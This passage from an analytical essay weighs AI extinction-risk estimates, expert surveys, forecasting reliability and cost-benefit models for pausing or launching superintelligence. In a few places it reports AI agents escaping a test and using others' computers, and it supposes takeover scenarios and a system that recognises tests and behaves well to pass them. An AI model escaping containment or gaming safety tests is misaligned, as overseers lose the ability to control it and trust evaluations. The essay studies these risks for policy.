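The temptation to free-ride is strongest for small countries. Suppose a safety programme costs $300 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that is worth $280 billion to Australia's 28 million people, so Australia would not pay for it alone. It is worth $3.4 trillion to 340 million Americans, more than eleven times the cost. If the programme works as assumed, the United States should pay for it out of self-interest alone, and free-riding cannot fully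 explain a failure to do so.

Competition with China may explain part of it. American leaders will expect little benefit from slowing down if they believe it would only hand China the lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think this belief could itself cause a race. They write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to improve safety both alone and with others while avoiding anything that would provoke a race.

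Like Trout, Leigh thinks companies invest too little in safety because their rivals share the benefit. He adds that politicians get little credit for averting a disaster, so they put off paying for prevention.

Milton Friedman made nearly the opposite complaint about FDA officials, that they were too cautious. An agency that licensed AI models could make both mistakes. Fear of blame would give it reason to delay a useful model that might cause an embarrassing accident, but much less reason to worry about extinction, since nobody would survive to blame it.

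## How likely extinction is and how far estimates can support a law

Even if extinction is the right kind of harm to justify regulation, its probability still matters. People have little reason to object to a training run with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone, but nearly everyone has a serious complaint against one with a 5% chance. Published estimates range from almost zero to almost certain. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

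### The main estimates

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all estimates of extinction risk but call this the best exercise of its kind in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

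The tournament is now four years old. AI Impacts has since repeated its survey of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method in late 2025. Experts using this method answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and answer again. The institute behind the tournament also questioned its standing panel of experts in 2026 and published the results as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

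Heads of AI companies rarely put a number on the risk. Dario Amodei did at an Axios event in September 2025, giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Altman and Hassabis signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority but gave no figure. Their employees have been more specific. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives figures from Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams.

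| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters (historical) | Late 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts (historical) | Late 2022 | The same | Median 3%; middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| AI Impacts survey (historical) | 2023 | AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"; no deadline | Median 5% |
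| AI Impacts survey, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | The same | Median 10%; mean 18.3% |
| Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| 272 experts, Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society within five years, from AI with dangerous capabilities | Mean 21.5% with no new safeguards |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | May–June 2026 | AI causing a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
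| Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Human extinction from AI within ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | Human extinction; no deadline stated | About 50% |
| Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70%, as reported |

Only the tournament and the last three rows are about extinction alone. Someone who expects humans to survive as powerless dependants of machines could give AI Impacts a high figure and the tournament a low one. Only 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

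The Delphi figure is the easiest to misread because it counts a loss of $100 billion, which would be a disaster but is nowhere near extinction. It also fits poorly with the 2026 panel's estimates. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. The panel put the chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would come by 2031 at one in four, which implies about a 15% chance of one by that date (0.62 × 0.25). The Delphi experts gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities alone, one of the 24 kinds of risk they rated, even though their threshold for deaths was a million rather than 50. Harms such as the collapse of democracy, which only the Delphi study counted, may explain part of the gap. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

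The employees' figures come from people who chose to speak. Irving and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind both gave theirs in interviews with Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behavior. Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

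### How people arrive at such numbers

Nobody can measure these probabilities, so forecasters rely on judgment and often split the question into steps. Kraus identifies three unsettled questions: how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. The figures below are invented, but they show how quickly answers to such questions can diverge.

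| Step | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence by 2100 | 50% | 90% |
| Nobody has learned to control it by then | 10% | 50% |
| It gets past human defences and takes power | 20% | 50% |
| It leaves no survivors | 40% | 60% |
| All four | 0.4% | 13.5% |

The two forecasters differ by at most a factor of five on any step, but their totals differ by a factor of 34. The last step, from catastrophe to extinction, is easy to forget. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if a scattered population survived.

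The total also depends on how a forecaster handles uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The average is 2.1%, although the true risk is probably far smaller. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. A legislature still needs the average to calculate expected deaths, while the spread shows how much a government could gain by finding out whether the true risk is high or low.

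Wording can change the answer as well. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group randomly assigns respondents one of three versions of its question, and that the 2023 medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the version. The higher median came from people asked about extinction through losing control of AI, even though that is only one way AI could cause it. In the latest survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain except by how people respond to questions.

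Some of the disagreement is about when a catastrophe might happen. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a major fall in population, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptical group's was 30%. Many of the sceptics apparently thought the danger was distant, which is a reason to delay a law but not to dismiss the risk.

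Forecasts can also change meaning when other people repeat them. The institute once reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. Forecasts can also agree because one repeats another. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. They typically gave the same answer as the surveyed researchers, probably because their training data included the published polls.

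### The case for ignoring the numbers

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic to accept these estimates, and argue that all three fail for extinction by AI.

An insurer prices a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a slightly different group might change the price by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. No past event resembles losing control of a superintelligence. People have used the extinction of other species, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that AI has killed too few people to give a useful trend, and that any trend would describe current systems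 instead of the future ones people fear.

A good theory can help estimate the chance of an event that nobody has experienced. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how an impact's energy relates to its frequency, so they can estimate the chance of one larger than any they have observed. But nobody has a tested theory that connects an AI system's abilities to the chance of losing control of it.

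Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's good record is almost no evidence that their estimates of rare events are accurate. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

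They also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They conclude that governments should not use such estimates to justify restricting AI development, and should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

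This is a convincing case against treating 3% as an actuarial estimate. It does not show that the risk is small, because an estimate of 0.38% is no better founded than one of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restrictions on development are likely to increase existential risk. A commenter on the essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk, and their argument contains no obvious answer.

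### What a refusal to estimate implies

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because other people can check who predicts AI progress well. That is true for questions that will be settled within a few years, such as whether AI causes an accident with 50 deaths by 2031, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way, because nobody would be alive to do it.

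A legislature has to make a decision even when the risk of extinction is unknown, because leaving the law as it is is also a decision. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and remove a tenth of whatever risk exists. At $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $3,400 trillion, so the rule is worth its cost if the risk of extinction is above about 1 in 340,000. A legislature that rejects the rule because the risk is unknown makes the same choice as one that is sure the risk is lower than that. It may also reject the rule for other reasons, such as doubting that it would work. But if it accepts that the rule would work, its decision involves a judgment about the probability of extinction, even if it never states a number.

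A ban that cost the country $30 trillion in lost benefits and removed half the risk would be worth its cost only if the risk were above about 1.8%. The median AI expert in the tournament put the risk above that level and the median superforecaster put it below, so the choice depends on figures that nobody can check. Unreliable estimates are therefore a much bigger problem for a ban than for a cheap precaution, which nearly everyone in the tournament should support if they think it would work. Narayanan and Kapoor's own preference for policies that make sense across a range of estimates supports much the same conclusion.

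According to another comment on their essay, both sides face the difficulty that a forecast of extinction by 2100 already includes a guess about what governments will do. Someone might put the risk at 0.5% because they expect a worldwide ban. If a legislature decided not to act because the figure was low, it would remove the basis for that figure. Lawmakers need estimates of the risk both with and without the law. Williams's 70% estimate has an explicit condition, as do the panel's separate figures for slow and rapid progress, but neither source compares the risk with and without a particular law.

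### Tiny chances of vast losses

Multiplying probabilities by losses can lead to absurd decisions when the probability is tiny. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magical powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a number of victims large enough to outweigh the doubt, so someone who decides by multiplying will hand over the money. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar mistake in some people's reasons for putting AI risk above everything else, and compare it to Pascal's argument for believing in God.

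The charge is fair against a claim that AI has a one in a billion chance of killing everyone. The expected loss among people now alive would be eight deaths, fewer than occur on American roads in an average two hours. To make that a top priority, an advocate has to count trillions of possible future people. A critic can also invent a similarly improbable disaster that regulation would cause, such as a ban depriving humanity of the only machine able to stop a fatal pandemic. No one could say which disaster was more likely, so comparing their expected losses would give no guidance.

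A 3% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 240 million lives, counting only people alive today. People routinely act on smaller chances. Households insure against fires that are much less likely in any given year, and astronomers warn governments when a sizeable asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. A critic who argues that the dangers of regulation offset a 3% risk of extinction would have to describe a disaster that regulation could cause and defend the claim that it is about as likely.

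The stranger could also claim that his threat had a 3% chance of being real, but nobody would believe him, because he offers no reason for the figure. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a real 1% risk would have drastic implications for policy. They object that nobody has justified figures of that size, which is different from objecting that a tiny chance should not sway policy.

A version of Pascal's mugging can arise even when the total risk is large. If extinction has a 5% chance and a law lowers that chance by one part in 50 million, the law has only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. Supporters of an expensive law therefore have to show that it would reduce the risk appreciably, not just that the risk is large.

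### Who has to prove what

Because the evidence is so thin, the outcome depends largely on who has to supply it. Narayanan and Kapoor want people who would restrict development to justify their estimates and answer the charge of bias. They do not ask the same of people who give low estimates, because nobody is using those estimates to limit anyone's freedom. This resembles Mill's presumption in favour of liberty, but that presumption does not protect a developer who exposes everyone else to danger. The law often places the burden of proof on people who want to impose such a risk. For example, the operator of a nuclear reactor has to satisfy the regulator before starting it.

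The precautionary principle favors protecting people exposed to a risk, though its versions differ greatly. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay precautions, but only if the precautions are cost-effective. A stronger version requires anyone who proposes a potentially dangerous activity to prove that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the stronger version would forbid precautions too, because they can also cause serious harm, as when patients die because a regulator delayed approving a drug.

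Neither developers nor critics of AI could meet a strict burden of proof. A developer relying on testing alone would need about three million consecutive tests without a disastrous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails this way less than once in a million uses. Even that would prove little about a system that can recognise when it is being tested. Requiring developers to meet a strict burden would therefore be a ban in practice. Critics could not prove in advance that AI would kill everyone, so requiring them to do so would leave development unrestricted however dangerous it was.

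The best argument for leaning towards the people at risk is that a legislature can repeal an unnecessary restriction on AI but cannot reverse an extinction. Suppose development has a value of 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is not, and the chance of disaster is 5%. Going ahead now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. If a delay reduces the value by 20 but reveals whether development is safe, the developer can avoid the disaster, and the expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 20 = 75. Waiting is then the better choice, even though going ahead has a positive expected value. But if researchers learn nothing in the meantime, the delay only reduces the expected value from 45 to 25.

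The irreversibility of extinction is a much stronger reason for a pause used for research than for one that only delays the same risk. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. A patient who dies before AI finds a cure does not benefit if the legislature later lifts the pause, and a country that loses its technical lead may not regain it.

A fairer arrangement would require each side to provide only the evidence it can. Critics would have to describe a plausible way for a system to kill people who never used it, and give evidence for the steps in that account that researchers can test. The developer, which has the training records and test results, would then have to show that its precautions kept the danger low. A temporary and inexpensive rule would need less evidence than a permanent ban.

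Public opinion is somewhat relevant to whether such a rule would be legitimate, but it is little evidence of whether the danger is real. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that in a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,100 American adults, 63% saw a real risk of AI destroying humanity. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause advanced development and 31% wanted to continue it. That month, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for global leadership in AI. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. These results make it harder to call the fear a fringe belief, but plenty of people still reject it.

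### What has moved the estimates

Faster progress is the clearest reason for higher estimates. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2059. A year later the date was 2047, and by the end of 2024 it was 2042. The 2026 panel put the risk of its catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and for simplicity treats everything else as slow, would put the overall risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If new models lead them to raise that 20% to 60%, the risk becomes 6.8%.

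The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are evidence that AI is difficult to control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said after them that he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. But the same events make it look less likely that nobody would respond, which is another step towards extinction. In a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable launches cyberattacks and a plague without anybody suspecting a machine. Kraus objected in 2025 that society would probably not sleepwalk into superintelligence in this way. In 2026 the victim noticed the attack, outside investigators traced it, companies paused training and legislators wrote bills. A forecaster should therefore raise the chance of losing control and lower the chance that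 nobody responds. The evidence for the second change is weaker, because these agents were much less capable of hiding than Sable.

Some recent arguments also suggest that the risk is lower. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises forecasts in which people gradually lose power to AI for assuming that technology advances without interruption and leaving out how society would shape it. This is a reason to lower estimates of a gradual catastrophe, but not of a sudden takeover. Kraus adds that AI might help researchers align its successors. He also doubts Yudkowsky's warning that methods which control a weaker system may fail on a stronger one, because Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why the break between the two should be so sharp.

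One way to test that dispute is to see whether the methods that control each generation of models keep working on much stronger ones. If they do, the fear of a sudden break becomes harder to defend, and if they repeatedly fail, so does the sceptics' confidence in gradual improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares might not accept the first result. According to Kraus, they claim that people cannot tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right, so almost no research finding would be able to reassure them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that extinction forecasts could in theory become reliable enough to use, but they do not expect this to happen soon.

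The institute's 22 forecasters tried to be more precise by looking for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The 2026 agents met part of that description, since they got out and used other people's computers, but OpenAI said it was able to contain them. The forecasters expected the answer to even one of their best questions to close only about one of the roughly 20 percentage points between the two groups.

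## How much risk the benefits of superintelligence could justify

Whether a project should go ahead depends on its benefits as well as the probability that it causes extinction. A patient may sensibly accept a 5% chance of dying in an operation that cures a fatal disease, but refuse the same risk for straighter teeth. Superintelligence might cure diseases and make nearly everyone richer, so a law that stops it could prevent these benefits as well as reduce the risk of extinction.

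Some of the gains from AI would go to people who never bought anything from the developer. If AI helps a company invent a vaccine, it benefits the patients who buy it and the neighbours who no longer catch the disease from them, and rival companies can learn from the idea. A developer that ignores the danger to strangers takes too many risks, but it may also do too little useful research because it can't charge strangers for the benefits. Anyone who counts the external harms of AI therefore has to count its external benefits too.

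### What safety is worth

Jones's figure of $100,000 a person for avoiding a 1% risk of death exceeds annual American GDP per person, which is about $85,000. The figure is so large because a person who dies loses all their remaining years. He compares it with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, although he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

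People should pay this much only if the money makes them safer. Jones therefore derives a rule for the share of income, s, to spend on reducing the risk:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. A $10 million life is worth about 180 years of average American consumption. If δ is 1% and η is 0.01, the product of the three terms is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income on safety.

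Jones's full model gives a much larger answer, 15.8% of GDP every year. This is the best level of spending in his main case, where it lowers the risk over ten years from 1% to 0.67%. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year on safety was worthwhile in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%. The best share of GDP averaged 8.1%, or 18.4% when he gave weight to as many future people as are alive today. But he chose the ranges himself, and nobody has measured how much safety a given sum would buy. The 65% is therefore a share of his assumed cases, not the probability that such spending is justified.

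These results don't yet support restricting development, because Jones assumes that companies will develop AI. People in his model give up some consumption to make AI safer but keep its benefits. Jones doesn't weigh the loss of those benefits under a ban against the risk in this calculation.

In some of the runs where it is best to spend nothing, the risk is tiny, so neither spending nor a ban would make sense. In others the risk is larger, but money can hardly reduce it. Safety research would then be a waste, but a ban might still be worthwhile because not building the system would be the only protection. Jones says that AI companies' actions have huge externalities, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would also slow development a little.

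### Growth against extinction

Jones had asked about development itself in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone, and looked for the largest risk worth taking. If V₀ is the value of the future without AI and V₁ its value with AI when people survive, the gamble is worthwhile when (1 − δ) × V₁ is greater than V₀. The largest acceptable risk is therefore:

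δ* = 1 − V₀ / V₁

The highest existential risk that the benefits of superintelligence could justify was estimated at about 33% under one common assumption about how much people gain from extra wealth, and 2% or less under another. If AI also halved mortality, the second figure rose to about 25%.

The 33% comes from log utility, under which each doubling of consumption does a person the same amount of good. Going from $2 million a year to $4 million helps as much as going from $20,000 to $40,000. At 10% growth, consumption doubles about every seven years, so the gains keep accumulating. With greater risk aversion, each doubling does less good than the one before, and the total benefit approaches a ceiling.

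A simplified version of the model gives similar results. If consumption is 1 today and c in some later year, that year is worth 6 + ln(c) under log utility and 6.5 − 1/(2c²) under greater risk aversion. Both formulas give 6 at today's standard of living, but the second never exceeds 6.5. The simplified version assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. Each year counts 2% less than the one before, half because people are impatient and half because they may have died of causes other than AI.

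| Assumption | Value without AI | Value with AI | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility | 350 | 550 | 36% |
| Greater risk aversion | 317 | 323 | 2% |
| Greater risk aversion, and AI halves mortality | 317 | 431 | 27% |

In the middle row, unlimited wealth could raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 6.5, so people who already live comfortably would risk their lives for a small gain. Longer life would justify more risk because each extra year is worth at least 6, however rich the person is. Halving mortality lowers the yearly discount from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the discounted total from 50 years to about 67. That alone would justify a risk of 1 − 50/67, or about 25%.

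The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction at 3%. That risk is too high to accept if people care little about becoming much richer and AI won't help them live longer, but easily low enough if they care a lot about becoming richer or AI does extend their lives. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a ban because they value wealth differently. Nobody has ever had the incomes in the model, so those views about wealth are untested. Someone living on a few dollars a day would also gain far more from growth than an average American, so the acceptable risk depends on whose preferences count.

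### How launching could raise life expectancy at 97% risk

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) surprised many readers because Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote it, had earlier helped make existential risk a subject of research. In the paper, he considers only people alive today, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure ageing as well as disease.

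In his simplest model, people have a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, they live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, they live another 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97.1%

At a 97% risk, people would almost certainly die immediately, but the 3% chance of 1,400 years still gives an average of 42.

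Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. This slightly understates the time people have left, because anyone who has reached 30 has already survived childhood. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. At 0.07%, a person who never aged would live about 1,400 years on average. The ends of the range would give 2,000 and 1,250 years, and with either figure the acceptable risk would stay above 96%, even if people had 45 years left instead of 40.

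The inputs are therefore reasonable, and small errors in them hardly matter. The important assumption is that superintelligence would end ageing if it didn't kill everyone. If it added only 20 years to each life, the acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The result also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one now. If people discount later years by 3% annually, the 40 years count as about 18 and the 1,400 as about 33. The acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 44%. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the acceptable risk rises to 72%.

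### When waiting is worth it

Launching now and never launching are not the only choices. In Bostrom's next model, safety research steadily lowers the risk, but people continue to die while they wait. He sets the ordinary death rate, m₀, at 1/40 a year and the rate after a successful launch, m₁, at 1/1,400. If research reduces the risk at a continuous rate r, his formula implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to:

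P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With no safety progress, r is zero and P* is 97%, as in the simplest model. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and P* is about 19%. If it removes half each year, P* is only 3.4%. People accept less risk when progress is fast because a short wait then improves safety a lot.

If the risk is now 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best delay is 9.4 years. A commenter on the paper's forum version pointed out that one entry in its table of delays is wrong. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

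A more important problem is that the formula overstates the deaths from waiting. It assumes a death rate of 1/40 a year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. A constant rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many of the deaths in the next few years. With the actual death rate, the formula gives a P* of about 6% instead of 19%. Someone starting at a 20% risk should then wait about 11 years instead of eight months, or slightly less because the people waiting would grow older.

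About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, delaying it by a year is worthwhile for people alive today if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Suppose research removes a tenth of the risk each year. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls by 2.5 points in the first year, so a year's delay is worthwhile. If it starts at 3%, it falls by only 0.3 points, and the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Fewer people would die because of a delay if superintelligence turned out not to cure ageing, or if specialised medical AI could find many of the same cures without it.

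### Moving fast and pausing briefly

In Bostrom's fuller models, the speed of safety research varies. He expects it to be moderate until companies have an AGI, because researchers can't examine a system that doesn't exist yet. Once an AGI exists, he assumes the risk falls very quickly for about four months, fairly quickly for another year, and then more slowly.

Bostrom finds that the best policy is usually to pause after AGI exists but before releasing it. With an initial risk of 20%, the best pause ranges from zero to 1.3 years across his eight scenarios. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they would often hurry, because safety research goes faster with a real system to study.

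At the rates of progress he assumes, a 1.3-year pause would still leave a risk of about 10%, down from 20%. His advice also assumes that a company can keep an AGI under control while researchers study it. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and if a much stronger system could do the same, reaching AGI quickly might be the dangerous part.

In another version of the model, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is and test it repeatedly. People then do better by deciding when to launch based on the results than by fixing a launch date beforehand. That supports requiring developers to show evidence of safety before release. In the model, however, the chance of failing a test equals the true risk of catastrophe. A dangerous system that recognised the tests and behaved well would pass them much more often, so the results could lead people to launch too early.

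Bostrom says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy. Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and a badly designed pause could make things worse, for instance by moving the work to less careful countries or by becoming a permanent ban. His analysis also leaves out future generations. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that considering only existing people is correct, though it might be part of a more plausible view.

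### The ten-year-old and the eighty-year-old

An average over everyone alive hides large differences in how much risk people of different ages could accept. Suppose a 10-year-old can expect to live another 65 years and an 80-year-old another 8, and a successful launch would give each of them 1,400. If both discount later years by 3% a year, the child's 65 years count as about 29, the older person's 8 as about 7, and the 1,400 as about 33. The child should then accept a risk of at most 12%, while the 80-year-old could accept up to 78%.

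Bostrom recognises this conflict and says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. He argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, it should launch sooner than the average suggests. But unlike surgery, which risks only the patient's life, an 80-year-old's choice of superintelligence at a 50% risk also imposes that risk on the child. This is the same problem as with the factory and its neighbours.

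Bostrom expects family affection to make little difference, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want to hurry for their parents'. The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that people care about much more than their own health and lifespan. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom himself observes that most people refuse even a fair coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

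The average also ignores how the gains are distributed. Suppose one survivor in ten receives the treatment for ageing and the others live as before. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, which would still justify a 77% risk, but nine people in ten would face that risk without benefiting. Bostrom notes that the leading country and the people who launch the system might gain more than others, but leaves the question outside the scope of his paper. The calculation also omits the possibility, raised by a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that whoever controlled a superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else, which some people might find worse than death.

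### Adding people who don't exist yet

Future generations can reverse the result completely. Suppose the survival of humanity is worth F additional years of future people's lives for each person now alive, whether or not anyone launches superintelligence. The condition in Bostrom's simplest model becomes:

x < 1,360 / (1,400 + F)

If F is zero, this gives the original 97%. If a population of eight billion lasted another 14,000 years, F would be 14,000 and the acceptable risk would be about 9%. If it lasted 140,000 years, the acceptable risk would be about 1%.

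Superintelligence could also help future generations by preventing nuclear wars and pandemics. If a successful launch doubled F from 14,000 to 28,000, the acceptable risk would rise from 9% to 52%. Caring about the distant future therefore doesn't automatically favour a ban, but it does favour waiting for safety research, because a delay of a few decades matters little over thousands of years.

People who give future generations even modest weight should wait much longer to launch superintelligence. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the delays for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who comes after them. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. The longer wait would cut their life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the chance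 of extinction from about 19% to 6%.

Commenters disagreed about whether people really have such preferences. One argued that Bostrom's reasoning would have led every earlier generation to risk human extinction for a slim chance of immortality. Another replied that falling birth rates and how people manage their money show little concern for distant descendants. He cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom separately noted that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones. But this spending is weak evidence that people would risk extinction for longer lives, because a government can neglect nuclear waste and still consider extinction a terrible loss.

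### An operation on everyone at once

Häggström criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent, which surgeons need even for an operation that would almost certainly help. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar objection in the forum discussion by saying that a patient can use an analysis of the risks without handing the decision to the analyst. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that the calculation doesn't give a developer the right to act on the result.

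A ban affects people without their agreement too. If it delayed a cure, some of the patients who died would have been willing to take the risk. Milton Friedman similarly complained that the victims of slow drug approval are invisible. But patients who take an unapproved drug mostly risk only their own lives, while building superintelligence to find a cure would risk everyone's. A strict believer in rights could say that nobody has a right to a cure obtained by endangering strangers. Mill's argument rested on utility, so he would have had to count the patients' deaths against the ban, but he might still have supported it if the danger was great enough.

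### Protecting people without counting future generations

People can reject Bostrom's conclusion without relying on trillions of future lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley base the case for prevention on the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for roads and pollution. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume it would lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

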